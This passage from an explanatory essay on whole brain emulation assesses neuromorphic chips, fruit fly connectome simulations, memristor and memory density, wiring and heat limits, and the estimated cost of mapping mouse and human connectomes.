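The benchmark offers a second way to estimate how much power a brain-sized machine would need. If 10^14 synapses each receive one spike a second, the machine has to process 10^14 synaptic events a second. That would take 1.3 megawatts at the Graphcore processors' 13 nanojoules per event, 7.4 megawatts at the 2023 GPU's 74 nanojoules, and 60 megawatts with the original SpiNNaker.

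These estimates are probably too low. The benchmark's neurons fire often and have many synapses, so the computer updates a neuron's voltage only about 0.8 times per synaptic event. Emulating a whole brain with 10^14 synapses and one spike per neuron per second would take nearly nine updates per event with the same time step. The computer would also have to send many spikes much further.

Senk and colleagues estimate that the brain uses 19 to 760 femtojoules per synaptic event. The Graphcore result is at least 17,000 times higher. BrainScaleS has reached 12 nanojoules per event, about as much as Graphcore, but only with a scaled-down version of the model. Its successor, BrainScaleS-2, has 256 synapses per neuron circuit and would need over 2,000 chips for the full model, according to Schöfmann and colleagues.

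Claims of brain-level efficiency usually count arithmetic operations rather than synaptic events. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, estimates that a brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. Intel claims up to 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule for Hala Point, within that range, but the Graphcore processors processed only about 76 million synaptic events per joule. An arithmetic operation on data already in place takes very little energy, whereas a synaptic event also takes energy to find the synapse and deliver the spike, plus a share of the energy used to update neurons.

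Olin-Ammentorp thinks memory is the more important gap. The largest of the 170 AI processors he surveyed holds 288 gigabytes. He estimates that a brain's synapses store between 59 and 590 terabytes.

### A fruit fly's brain on Loihi 2

The cortical benchmark has random wiring, which a machine can spread fairly evenly over its cores, but real wiring is less regular. To test how the hardware handles real wiring, Wang and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories ran a map of an adult fruit fly's brain on Loihi 2. They describe it as the first nontrivial, biologically realistic connectome on neuromorphic hardware.

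The map has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The model combines multiple synapses between the same two neurons into one stronger connection, which leaves about 15 million connections. It uses simple integrate-and-fire neurons, all signals take 1.8 milliseconds to arrive, and the connections never change.

The network was hard to fit on the chips because a few neurons have far more connections than the rest. One receives input from 10,356 others, and its synapses would not fit in any single core's memory. Wang and colleagues first tried storing each incoming neuron's synapses together, but they had to limit every neuron to 4,096 inputs and still needed 20 chips. They then noticed that many inputs to a neuron have the same strength and delay, and so have the same effect on it. Giving each set of matching inputs one shared entry in memory reduced the largest number of entries for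 any neuron from 10,356 to 165, and the whole network then fitted on 12 chips.

This method works only if the strengths never change. If the fly could learn, inputs that started with identical strengths would come to differ, and each would need its own entry. The method also increases the number of packets, because the sending core has to address each target separately.

To check the model, Wang and colleagues stimulated about 20 neurons that respond to sugar and compared the resulting activity with results from Brian 2, a standard simulator running on a conventional computer. Most firing rates matched. The differences came from simplifying how the stimulus reached the neurons and from limiting about 1,100 unusually strong connections to fit Loihi 2's number format. Wang and colleagues then made all the neurons fire at higher rates to see how the simulation's speed changed.

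| Average spikes per neuron per second | Seconds to simulate one second, Brian 2 | Seconds to simulate one second, Loihi 2 |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.1 (sugar test) | 4.4 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 10.1 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 10.7 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 14.0 | 5.8 |

Loihi 2 was about 80 times faster than Brian 2 in the sugar test but only 2.4 times faster at the highest spike rate. This is consistent with Loihi 2's design, which saves work when neurons are silent. Human neurons probably average around one spike per second, so the result is promising for speed. But it doesn't show that Loihi 2 beats the best conventional software, because the comparison didn't include an optimised GPU program.

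The result is much less promising for size. Each chip held about 11,500 neurons and 1.25 million connections, or around 1 percent of Loihi 2's stated capacity for each. At that density, 10^14 synapses would fill about 69,000 Hala Points and could use up to 180 megawatts. If we count all 50 million of the fly's original synapses, the figures fall to about 21,000 machines and 54 megawatts. The right figure depends partly on how often pairs of human neurons share several synapses. A better layout should help, since the fly model used only 56 percent of the cores' memory on average. Wang and colleagues could not use more because of a limit on the size of the routing programs. But even with the memory full, engineers would need far more than 780 machines.

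Ye has since run a larger fly connectome, with 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections, on a single low-cost FPGA. This connectome covers the brain and the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Across 2,000 tests with images of handwritten digits as visual input, the FPGA took an average of 87 milliseconds to compute each 100 milliseconds of activity. It fell slightly behind real time when the input was a constant white image. Loihi 2 beat real time by a much wider margin in Wang and colleagues' sugar test.

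The FPGA needed only one chip because it kept only the neurons' states on the chip and stored the connections in ordinary external memory, which is slower to reach but holds much more. It also queued each new spike as one short record, instead of one for each of the neuron's outgoing connections (about 150 on average), which cut memory traffic by more than half. Ye's preprint has not yet been peer reviewed, but it suggests that putting all the synapses beside the processors may not be the best choice for a model that only has to keep up with a living brain.

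### Whether the special chips are worth building

Some of the strongest criticism comes from people who build or use these machines. Senk and colleagues, including Furber and one of the designers of BrainScaleS, argue that a dedicated machine is justified only if it outperforms mass-produced processors running the best available software. Custom chips have often failed this test on the cortical benchmark, partly because GPUs are made with new manufacturing processes years earlier.

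Limited flexibility is another problem. Schöfmann and colleagues note that Loihi and TrueNorth restrict neuron behaviour, delays and the precision of synaptic strengths. Loihi 2 lets users program their own neuron models, but more complicated neurons take up more of each core's memory. FPGAs can run almost any model, though a new one may require engineers to redesign the circuit. If an emulation needs hundreds of compartments per neuron, most of the announced capacities won't apply.

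Learning is a bigger gap. Several of these chips support it, and Zhejiang University says Darwin-III can learn in real time. But the fly model on Loihi 2 had fixed connections, and the cortical benchmark doesn't test learning. Senk and colleagues say a simulator can replace the individual connection strengths in each group of neurons with a single average and still pass. They add that researchers can't yet use even the best simulators to study learning in models much larger than the benchmark.

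The software is also immature. Senk and colleagues did not compare the time and energy needed to set up a network, because they thought the software was not ready for a meaningful comparison. Wang and colleagues had to work out by trial and error which neurons would fit on which core. They expect the slow steps in loading the fly's brain to become a more serious problem with larger networks.

Kudithipudi and colleagues argue that neuromorphic chips save energy by keeping memory close to computation, communicating only when something happens, and learning locally, without sending errors back through the whole network. Many of them have a stake in the technology, since they include Furber and engineers who work on Loihi and SpiNNaker2. They accept that conventional engineering could eventually achieve the same savings, but think copying evolution's solutions will be quicker. They also acknowledge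 that neuron counts leave out much of what matters, and that important problems remain at every level from chips to software.

On scale, they compare the field to deep learning before 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network running on just two GPUs, won wide attention for the approach. They suggest that a small neuromorphic system might have a similar success and attract the investment needed for much larger ones. This is a reasonable hope for neuromorphic computing as a business, but it has little bearing on brain emulation. Investors would fund whatever application succeeded first, which might be a hearing aid or a robot that needs few synapses per neuron.

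*Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) provides some evidence for the energy savings. It reports that Loihi 2 used much less energy than conventional hardware to simulate a worm's nervous system. Most of the saving came from finishing sooner, and a little came from drawing less power. A machine with a million chips could lose that advantage if it spent too much time passing spikes between them.

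Kudithipudi and colleagues list real-time simulation of a full human brain as one reason to build larger systems, and they expected machines with more than 10 billion neurons by 2026. A machine with 10 billion neurons would have 12 percent as many neurons as a human brain. If it had as few synapses per neuron as Hala Point, it would have about 1.1 trillion synapses, or about 1 percent of the brain's total.

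## How densely synapses can be packed and wired in silicon

The memory built into a 32-nanometre chip of about 2010 could hold roughly half a million synaptic strengths per square millimetre, at one byte each. A human cortex has 1 to 3 billion synapses beneath each square millimetre of its surface. Neither the chip's 32 nanometres nor the similar width of the gap at a synapse determines how much room a whole synapse needs, in tissue or in silicon, so the similarity does not support Cannell's expectation that size would not be an obstacle.

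### Counting synapses per square millimetre

Working devices are larger than process names such as "32 nanometres" suggest. In Intel's version, neighbouring transistor gates were 112.5 nanometres apart, and one bit of SRAM, the fast memory beside a processor's logic, filled a square about 410 nanometres wide. A synapse also needs much more space than its gap, because an axon and a dendrite have to reach it. At a billion synapses per cubic millimetre, each one has an average of one cubic micrometre of tissue.

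Most writers put the density of synapses in human cortex at a billion per cubic millimetre, which is probably too high. BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex* quotes that density alongside a total of 150 trillion synapses, which would then fill only 150 cubic centimetres. That is a ninth of the brain, and the cortex is much larger. Direct counts are lower: Plaza-Alonso and colleagues report 410 million per cubic millimetre and compare it with the 490 million that the same method found in one layer of another human area. The usual figure is closer to the density in rats. *Three-dimensional distribution of cortical synapses* reports an average of 870 million in the part of rat cortex that handles touch, ranging from 470 million in the deepest layer to 1.2 billion in the fourth.

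The human neocortex is 2.69 millimetres thick on average, according to BioNumbers' *Neocortical thickness*. At that thickness, the direct counts give 1.1 to 1.3 billion synapses per square millimetre of surface, and the usual figure gives 2.7 billion. To match this in a single layer, a chip would have to fit each synapse into a square 19 to 30 nanometres wide. Synapses in the cortex can be much larger because they are stacked two or three thousand deep.

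The table compares this with several kinds of memory, assuming one byte per synapse. The last column gives the number of 300-millimetre wafers (the discs on which factories make chips) needed to hold the neocortex's estimated 164 trillion synapses.

| Type of memory | Gigabits per mm² | Synapses per mm² | Wafers for a neocortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM, 32-nanometre process | 0.0042 | 0.5 million | 4,400 |
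| SRAM, 2-nanometre process | 0.038 | 4.8 million | 490 |
| DRAM, one layer | 0.36–0.59 | 45–74 million | 31–52 |
| DRAM, twelve layers | 4.3–7.1 | 540–890 million | 31–52 |
| 3D flash, 332 layers | 37.6 | 4.7 billion | 0.5 |
| *Human cortex* | – | 1.1–2.7 billion | – |

The 2-nanometre figure comes from TSMC's *Memory*, and Intel has reached almost the same density with its 18A process. The DRAM figures come from Ahmad, Wong and Nishball's *ISSCC 2026* (2026), a review of that year's main chip-circuit conference, and the higher one is their estimate. Multiplying the DRAM figures by twelve is optimistic because a real stack loses some area to the vertical connections between its layers.

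SRAM made at 32 nanometres was therefore 2,000 to 5,000 times less dense than the cortex, and the best SRAM today is still over 200 times less dense. But Cannell proposed memristors, which can be much smaller. A device that fits where two wires cross needs a square twice as wide as the wire, since each wire must have a gap beside it. With 32-nanometre wires, that allows 244 million devices per square millimetre, so matching the cortex would take roughly 5 to 11 layers. Stacking that many is not absurd, since flash now has 332 layers, but nobody could manufacture such a device in 2011.

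### Flash has the density but not the access

The flash chip in the table exceeds the cortex's synapse density. Kioxia's *Development of a 10th Generation 2Tb 4b/cell BiCS FLASH™ product* (2026) describes a chip that stores four bits in each cell, so a one-byte strength takes two cells. At four bytes per synapse, enough for a rough strength and a short address, the chip would still hold about 1.2 billion synapses per square millimetre, which is within the range of the direct counts.

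Reading the strengths back out is much harder. The chip holds 2 terabits, or 250 gigabytes. Tom's Hardware reports that its interface is eight bits wide and makes 4.8 billion transfers a second, so it can move 4.8 gigabytes a second. (The site gives 600 megabytes, which is the rate for a single data line.) Reading the whole chip therefore takes at least 52 seconds. If neurons fire once a second, the machine must read each strength about once a second, so this limit alone would make the emulation about 50 times slower than a brain.

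A wider interface would help only up to a point, because flash cells are connected in long vertical strings and the chip can read only one cell in each string at a time. Kioxia's chip has six sections that can read independently, so it can read only a tiny fraction of its cells at once. In the cortex, by contrast, any synapse can act whenever a spike reaches it.

Writing is slower still, at just over 85 megabytes a second, so filling the chip takes about 49 minutes. That would be fast enough to load a copied brain, since the machine could load all its chips at once, but too slow to run one that learns by changing many synapses every second.

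Stacked DRAM comes closer to what an emulation needs. Ahmad and colleagues report that Samsung's newest stack holds 36 gigabytes and delivers 3.3 terabytes a second, so it can read out everything it holds in 11 milliseconds, or about 90 times a second. Around 4,600 of these stacks could hold the synaptic strengths of a neocortex.

The remaining problem is energy. One of the most efficient links between neighbouring chips that Ahmad and colleagues describe uses 0.36 picojoules per bit. Sending 164 trillion one-byte strengths across such a link every second would take about 470 watts, more than 20 times what the whole brain uses, and the arithmetic would take more. A synapse avoids this energy use because it stores and applies its strength in the same place.

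### How a memristor crossbar works

A memristor crossbar also computes in the same place that it stores data. It consists of one set of parallel wires laid across another, with a memristor at every crossing. The horizontal wires act as axons and the vertical wires as dendrites. Each memristor's conductance, which measures how easily current flows through it, represents the strength of one synapse.

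To use the array, a circuit applies voltages to the horizontal wires. By Ohm's law, the current through each memristor equals its conductance times the voltage across it. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents that flow into one vertical wire add up. *Design Space Exploration of In-Memory Computing Implementations for Discrete Fourier Transform* (2026) gives the total for vertical wire i as

I_i = G_i1 × V_1 + G_i2 × V_2 + … + G_iM × V_M

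where V_j is the voltage on horizontal wire j and G_ij is the conductance of the memristor where the two wires cross. Suppose a vertical wire has memristors of 10 and 30 microsiemens, with 0.1 volts on the first input and 0.2 on the second. The currents are 1 and 6 microamps, so the wire carries 7. No processor has fetched a number or multiplied anything.

All the wires do this at once, so an array with 512 wires in each direction performs 262,144 multiplications in a single step. This is the simultaneous access to memory that Cannell wanted.

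### What limits the crossbar

The arithmetic is only as accurate as the memristors. A cell that stores six bits needs 64 distinguishable conductance levels, and those levels must remain stable. In *The Brain of a New Machine*, Versace and Chandler (2010) noted that a memristor's state fades over hours to centuries, depending on the material, and that making it more stable often takes more energy. They also reported a high failure rate, but thought brain-like designs could tolerate it. That may be true of random errors, but slow drift in one direction would be more harmful to a copied brain because it would change many of the synaptic strengths the copy was supposed to preserve.

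Stray currents are another problem. To read one memristor, a circuit puts a voltage on its horizontal wire and measures the current on its vertical wire. But current can also flow through a neighbouring memristor to a different vertical wire, back through a second one to another horizontal wire, and through a third to the wire being measured. Larger arrays have more of these "sneak paths". Engineers can block them by giving each memristor its own transistor, diode or other switch, but this makes the cell larger or harder to manufacture. *Current Should Not Sneak* (2026) instead explores encoding the data so that troublesome patterns never occur. It treats digital storage as a first step towards computing in the array. In an emulation, such a code would reduce synapse density, because storing arbitrary synaptic strengths would take extra cells.

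Sneak paths and the resistance of long, thin wires keep arrays small. *An Instruction Set Architecture for IMPLY-based Memristive Processing-in-Array* (2026) calls a 512 by 512 array "fairly large, but reasonably attainable". An average neocortical neuron has about 10,000 synapses, so its inputs would have to be divided among at least 20 such arrays. Each array produces an analogue current, and a digital machine would need converter circuits to turn all 20 currents into numbers before adding them. Memristor density doesn't account for the space and energy these converters use.

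*CENTAUR* mentions slow sensing (reading the memory cells) as a limit on the speed of earlier chips that compute in non-volatile memory. Its own design pairs resistive memory with DRAM and computes digitally, which gives up part of the crossbar's simplicity.

Crossbars also waste devices when neurons are sparsely connected, as they are in the brain, because a crossbar has a device at every crossing, whether or not the two neurons are connected. In the model used for the cortical benchmark, only about 5 percent of the possible pairs among its 77,000 neurons are connected, so a single crossbar for the whole model would leave about 95 percent of its 5.9 billion memristors unused. Splitting the network into small groups of well-connected neurons would waste fewer devices but send more spikes between arrays.

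Learning wears the devices out, because each change to a synapse is a write. TSMC tested a magnetic memory, which like a memristor stores data as resistance, through a million write cycles with very few failures. That is plenty for a car's software, one of its intended uses, but a synapse that changed once a second would reach a million changes in 12 days, and one that changed once a minute would take about two years. TSMC plans a version with a hundred times the endurance, so wear may be one of the easier limits to overcome.

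### What HP and DARPA promised

The engineer Leon Chua proposed the memristor in 1971, and HP Labs announced a working one in 2008. That year, DARPA, the US military's research agency, started the SyNAPSE programme to build brain-like hardware. HP designed a memristor-based processor for the programme, and Versace and Chandler's group at Boston University wrote the brain model that would run on it.

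Versace, Chandler and HP's Stan Williams were very optimistic. Versace and Chandler wrote that powerful brain-like systems would run on cheap, widely available hardware "within five years", and expected to fit a general-purpose, mammal-like intelligence into a shoebox. Williams predicted memristor memory with a petabit per square centimetre within a couple of decades. Today's densest flash stores about 3.8 trillion bits per square centimetre, around 270 times less than Williams predicted.

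DARPA's goals for the hardware were a million neurons and 10 billion synapses per square centimetre, with a total power of one kilowatt. The synapse goal equals 100 million per square millimetre. The counts above imply that the cortex is 11 to 27 times as dense, although Versace and Chandler believed that DARPA's goals matched it.

SyNAPSE fell far short of DARPA's target for synapse density. Its best-known product, IBM's TrueNorth, uses ordinary digital memory and has 256 million synapses on the whole chip, whereas DARPA had hoped for 39 times that many on each square centimetre. A researcher at Hewlett Packard Labs and another at the start-up Rain Neuromorphics still expected neuromorphic computing to be widespread as early as the mid-2020s, according to *Brain-inspired computing for a post-Moore's Law era* (2020).

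Progress since then has been modest. *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability* (2026) reports learning in physical arrays, which addresses two of the main doubts about the technology. It cites earlier work that includes a passive crossbar of about 4,000 memristors, with no transistor at each crossing, and a 4-megabit array that computes with eight-bit precision. The crossbar has fewer memristors than an average cortical neuron has synapses. The 4-megabit array could store about half a million synaptic strengths at eight bits each, enough for 50 neurons.

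Arrays that only store data are bigger. The magnetic memory that TSMC presented in 2026 was a 168-megabit test chip, but its density was 16 megabits per square millimetre, less than half that of the best SRAM. DIGITIMES's *Rare Huawei-ByteDance alliance unveils RRAM AI chip* reports that the two companies and researchers from Tsinghua University showed an AI chip based on resistive memory the same year. Memristors have moved beyond the laboratory, but after 18 years they have not reached the density that made them attractive for emulation.

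### Wires take more room than synapses

So far the comparison has covered only the synapses. In a brain-like machine, the wires between neurons can take up far more space. Boahen (2022), in *Dendrocentric learning for synthetic intelligence*, worked out how much wire a network needs on a flat chip and in a solid block. He assumed that each neuron has one wire running the full length of the chip, plus a short local wire for each synapse. Since the wires fill the chip, a network of M neurons with n synapses each needs

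W = M × (W^(1/D) + n)

units of wire, where D is 2 for a flat chip and 3 for a block. W appears on both sides because more wire makes the chip bigger, which makes every long wire longer. In Boahen's example, 256 neurons with 80 synapses each need 102,400 units of wire on a flat chip but only about 28,300 in a block.

The advantage grows quickly with size. For 16 billion cortical neurons with 10,000 synapses each, and wires spaced 0.1 micrometres apart, the equation gives a flat chip 1.6 kilometres wide or a cube 1.3 centimetres wide. The flat chip's width is exaggerated, since most cortical neurons connect mainly to nearby cells and real chips have several layers of wiring. The cube is also unrealistic, because it would need about 131,000 layers of wire.

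Flat neuromorphic chips avoid the problem by sending neurons' addresses over a few shared wires, a method called packet switching. Ten wires are enough to identify any of 1,024 neurons, since ten binary digits have 1,024 combinations. But a single spike then becomes ten or more signals. Boahen estimates that packet switching always saves space but saves energy only in networks with more than about 200,000 neurons.

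Separate wires in a three-dimensional chip would take up about as much room as packet switching does on a flat chip, and would use less energy. The energy saving matters because, as Boahen estimates in *3D Silicon Brains*, communicating an artificial neuron's output takes 1,000 times as much energy as computing it.

Manufacturers can already stack chips, but the connections between layers are sparse by the standards of a brain. In 2026 Intel presented a processor with two bonded layers that moved data almost 40 percent faster than a flat version, with little effect on energy efficiency. The connections between its layers are 9 micrometres apart. That spacing allows about 12,000 connections per square millimetre, or one for every six neurons beneath a square millimetre of cortex, so emulated neurons would have to share the vertical wires.

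### Heat limits how much a stack can do

Stacking shortens the wires but leaves less surface for heat to escape. A flat chip's surface grows in proportion to its wiring, but a block has much less surface for its volume. Boahen considers a network in which synapses per neuron rise with the square root of the number of neurons. With 100 times as many neurons, a block containing this network would produce 1,000 times as much heat but have only 100 times the surface, so each square centimetre would have to shed ten times as much heat.

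As a network grows, a smaller fraction of its neurons must signal to keep the temperature steady. Boahen found that on a flat chip every neuron in a layer can signal, but in a block only a fixed number can, however large the layer is. Signaling is similarly sparse in real brains, where a cortical neuron that fires once a second is silent for about 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds.

The same limit helps explain why flash can have 332 layers while processors have two. Nearly all the cells in a flash chip are idle at any moment, and they keep their data without power. The circuits that control them are on a single separate layer. Heat and power still become a concern when manufacturers stack many finished flash chips in one package. Kioxia found that idle chips in a stack drew tens of milliamps each, and had to add a circuit that cuts this to a fraction of a milliamp.

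#### Boahen's artificial dendrite

If only a few neurons can signal at once, each signal has to carry more information. Boahen proposed that neurons could learn from the order in which spikes arrive along a dendrite, instead of giving each synapse a precise strength. In his computer model of a 60-micrometre stretch of dendrite, when spikes reached neighbouring synapses 7 milliseconds apart, in order from the tip, a raised voltage travelled towards the cell body. The model needed nearly four times as many sodium channels as an earlier one used, though Boahen points out that other parts of a neuron have far more.

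Boahen suggested imitating a stretch of dendrite in silicon with a transistor that has several gates in a row, each containing a ferroelectric material that remembers its state. StatNano (2022) reports his estimate that a device 1.5 micrometres long could stand in for 15 micrometres of dendrite with five synapses. If each synapse occupied a 0.3-micrometre square, a layer would hold 11 million per square millimetre, and matching the cortex would take about 100 to 240 layers. The following year, Boahen's group and the chipmaker GlobalFoundries presented a modified transistor that switches on only if voltage pulses arrive in the right order, according to StatNano (2023).

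The device addresses the heat problem more directly than smaller transistors would, but it is better suited to new AI systems than to emulation, which has to follow the same rules as the neurons it copies. If the precise strengths of synapses matter in the cortex, as most models assume, hardware that responds only to the order of spikes would leave out something the emulation needs. If Boahen is right about dendrites, the device could be very useful, but today's models would be missing something important.

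### Whether an emulation needs this density

A machine can emulate a brain without being as dense as one. The 164 terabytes needed to store a neocortex's synaptic strengths would fit on about 50 wafers of ordinary DRAM, and the Colossus cluster already has nearly 50 times that much memory. Even in 2011, a few thousand wafers of SRAM could have stored them. The fourth premise therefore holds for storage if the machine can fill a building. Waiting for denser chips would save money and electricity but would not remove a basic obstacle.

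The premise does not hold for a machine the size of a brain, mainly because of power. Even at the efficiency of the best full-scale run of the cortical benchmark, a brain-sized model would use about 1.3 megawatts. If the machine were packed into a brain's volume, it would give off nearly a kilowatt per cubic centimetre, compared with less than 20 milliwatts in a living brain. It has to be spread out for cooling, so denser memory would not make it much smaller unless each synaptic event also used far less energy.

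## Mapping the wiring

No one has mapped the wiring of a whole mammalian brain. The largest complete connectomes are of the fruit fly, which has about 166,000 neurons in its brain and nerve cord. The largest piece of human brain that researchers have imaged finely enough to see individual synapses is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole.

The fifth premise is that researchers know how the cortex is wired or can find out. They don't know yet, but they could in principle find out, since preserved tissue stays still for as long as the imaging takes. The obstacle is cost. With 2023 methods, mapping one human brain would cost at least $11 trillion, mostly to pay people to correct the software's mistakes. Newer methods might reduce that to between $100 billion and $3 trillion.

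### How researchers make a connectome

Mapping destroys the brain. Technicians preserve its structure with chemicals as the animal dies, remove it, and stain it with a heavy metal such as osmium so that cell membranes show up under an electron microscope. They then cut it into sections, usually 30 to 100 nanometres thick. The sections must be this thin because the finest axons are only about 50 nanometres wide. Technicians must also cut a large brain into slabs about a millimetre thick, which Zanichelli and colleagues say becomes harder as brains get bigger.

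Identifying synapses requires images with a resolution of 10 to 20 nanometres. At 10 nanometres, a cubic millimetre of tissue contains 10^15 voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once and can record 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts. Over months of operation, with time lost to changing samples and repairs, the average falls to between 100 and 200 million. At that rate, one machine takes two to four months to image a cubic millimetre.

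Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron through them. For the latest fly map, Google used one AI model to fill the thin gaps where the tissue had been cut into blocks and another to fill the space inside each cell membrane, according to International Business Times Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*.

Even rare tracing errors add up. A millimetre of axon crosses 50,000 images if they are 20 nanometres apart. A program that makes an error only once in 100,000 images would still make at least one on about four in ten such axons. The error may split one neuron into several pieces or join two neurons together, and either can add false connections to the map or leave out real ones.

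People therefore have to proofread the result, which takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron but 40 hours or more for a large mouse neuron, according to *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026). Schons, who also worked on the State of Brain Emulation report, calls proofreading by far the least scalable step.

### What they have mapped

| Nervous system or sample | Neurons | Synapses | Completeness |
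|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a worm | About 300 | – | Complete, in about ten datasets |
| Female fruit fly, brain (2024) | 139,000 | 50 million | Complete |
| Adult fruit fly, brain and nerve cord (June 2026) | About 160,000 | – | Complete |
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord (September 2026) | 166,000 | About 125 million | Complete |
| Larval zebrafish, brain | About 140,000 | – | Imaged and traced, with proofreading under way |
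| Mouse visual cortex, 1 mm³ (MICrONS, 2025) | About 120,000 | 523 million | About 1,700 neurons proofread by January 2025 |
| Human temporal cortex, about 1 mm³ (H01, 2024) | About 16,000 | 150 million | 104 neurons proofread at first release |

According to Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*, the first worm connectome, published in 1986, took more than ten years to complete. The researchers had bought a computer to do the tracing, but it was far too weak, so they circled neurons on photographic prints with coloured markers instead.

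Proofreading the 2024 fly brain map took researchers at more than 50 laboratories and a group of volunteers an estimated 33 years of effort, according to Cambridge Network's *Whole brain connectome of fruit fly is most complex brain ever mapped*. That is about half an hour per neuron, assuming a working year of 2,000 hours.

Two larger fly maps followed in 2026. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* describes the June map as the first to cover an adult fly's whole central nervous system. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that the September map, of a male, lets researchers compare the sexes. The male map took about ten years, and a Russian news article, *10 лет, 166 000 нейронов и 125 млн связей* (2026), says that even a brain this small required a lot of manual checking. The Russian article gives the number of synapses as 125 million,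 while International Business Times Australia gives more than 300 million.

The zebrafish would be the first vertebrate with a complete brain map. Janelia, the Virginia research campus that also worked on the male fly, expects proofreading to take about 35 person-years, or again half an hour per neuron. Schons expected the finished map in 2026. The project also recorded the fish's neural activity before preserving its brain. *Recurrent Networks Across Inter- and Intra- Regions*, a 2026 conference poster from Harvard, describes recording a fish's neurons and muscles while it watched visual stimuli, then reconstructing its brain.

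The MICrONS project did something similar with a mouse. Researchers recorded activity in its visual cortex while it watched films and YouTube clips, then cut the same cubic millimetre of tissue into more than 25,000 slices, according to Lab Manager. Software detected nearly all of the synapses in the MICrONS and H01 samples, and people have checked only about 1 percent of the neurons. Many axons also extend beyond the samples, so their targets are unknown. This is a particular problem for H01, a slab only 170 micrometres thick that surgeons removed from an epilepsy patient.

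These samples are more useful for learning the general rules of cortical wiring than for copying a brain. They show how nearby cells connect, but reveal little about connections between distant regions. Rules learned from mice may not apply to people. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a study finding that neurons in macaque cortex receive two to five times fewer synapses than those in mice. They recommend sampling small pieces from many areas of several human brains, because even the ratio of local to distant connections is poorly known. The fly maps suggest that cell types alone won't be enough to predict wiring, since some types of neuron occur in both sexes but connect to different neighbours in each.

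### The price of a mouse brain

The first worm connectome cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent zebrafish work costs about $100 per neuron, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, which is consistent with Schons's figure of over $10 million for the project. But costs per neuron in a fish or fly don't reliably predict costs in a mammal. A mouse brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fly brain but 10,000 times the volume, so it has about 20 times as much tissue to image per neuron.

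In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published the best-known estimate of the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. According to Schons, the trust estimated $200 to $300 million for imaging, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, and $7 to $21 billion for proofreading. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit developing a way to automate proofreading, adds $400 million a year for two years to align the images and trace the neurons. E11 Bio says proofreading accounts for more than 95 percent of the cost, but on these figures the share is 86 to 95 percent.

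Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that the proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years, which implies pay and overheads of $70,000 to $210,000 per person per year. The estimate allows only about three hours per neuron, while a large cortical neuron can take 40. Many mouse neurons are smaller and simpler, but if the average is much more than three hours, the estimate is too low.

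Automation has since lowered the estimate considerably, at least in theory. In 2025 Google researchers introduced PATHFINDER, an AI system that proposes ways to join fragments of neurons and then checks whether the result is shaped like a real neuron. They reported an 84-fold increase in proofreading speed. Schons gives the new rate as about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. If that is an hour of one person's work, a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours, or 3,700 person-years. At $10 an hour, a rate that Zanichelli and colleagues give for outsourced proofreaders, this would cost $74 million. At $35 an hour, the lowest rate implied by Wellcome's figures, it would cost $260 million, about as much as imaging.

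Schons concludes that a full map of the mouse brain is now possible in about five years for $100 million, but later in the same essay he puts the cost of the first one in the low hundreds of millions. The higher figure is easier to believe, since imaging alone was expected to cost at least $200 million. PATHFINDER's results, reported in a preprint, come from unusually good images, so the system may do worse on other data. The largest mouse projects now under way aim for 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 percent of the brain. One of them, led by the Allen Institute, plans to use two 91-beam microscopes for five years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain in the same time would take 40 to 50 of these microscopes, at least twice as many as Wellcome assumed.

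### Scaling up to a human brain

The human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain and 1,200 times as many neurons. In the table, the human figures for Wellcome's proofreading estimate scale with the number of neurons, and all the other costs scale with volume.

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Brain volume | 0.5 cm³ | 1,200 cm³ |
| Imaging | $200–300 million | $480–720 billion |
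| Aligning and tracing | $800 million | $1.9 trillion |
| Proofreading, 2023 methods | $7–21 billion | $9–26 trillion |
| Proofreading with PATHFINDER | $74–260 million | $180–620 billion |
| Raw images at 10 nanometres | 1 exabyte | 2.4 zettabytes |

Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging a human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes, which is consistent with the speed of current machines. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a human brain contains 1.2 × 10^21 voxels, so a microscope that records 200 million voxels a second would need 190,000 years. Finishing in ten years would take 19,000 such microscopes, or 38,000 at half the speed. Each microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, and only a handful of facilities in the world have several fast ones.

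Proofreading a human brain by the older methods is not feasible. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calculates that it would take about 300 billion person-hours, or 150 million working years, at the rate experts achieved on H01 (over 3.5 hours per neuron). The true figure would be higher because the experts followed each neuron only to the edge of the sample. PATHFINDER would reduce the work to about 18 billion hours, or 9 million working years, which is still far too much for any project to date.

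Even with PATHFINDER, the costs in the table add up to about $3 trillion. Schons puts the first human connectome at about $100 billion, which he gets by multiplying his newer mouse estimate by 1,000. Multiplying by 2,400, the ratio of the brains' volumes, would give a few hundred billion. In the online summary of their report, Zanichelli and colleagues show the cost falling towards $1 per neuron by 2030, or $86 billion for a human brain. That would require costs to fall a hundredfold from the zebrafish project's level within a few years, for neurons that are much harder to trace.

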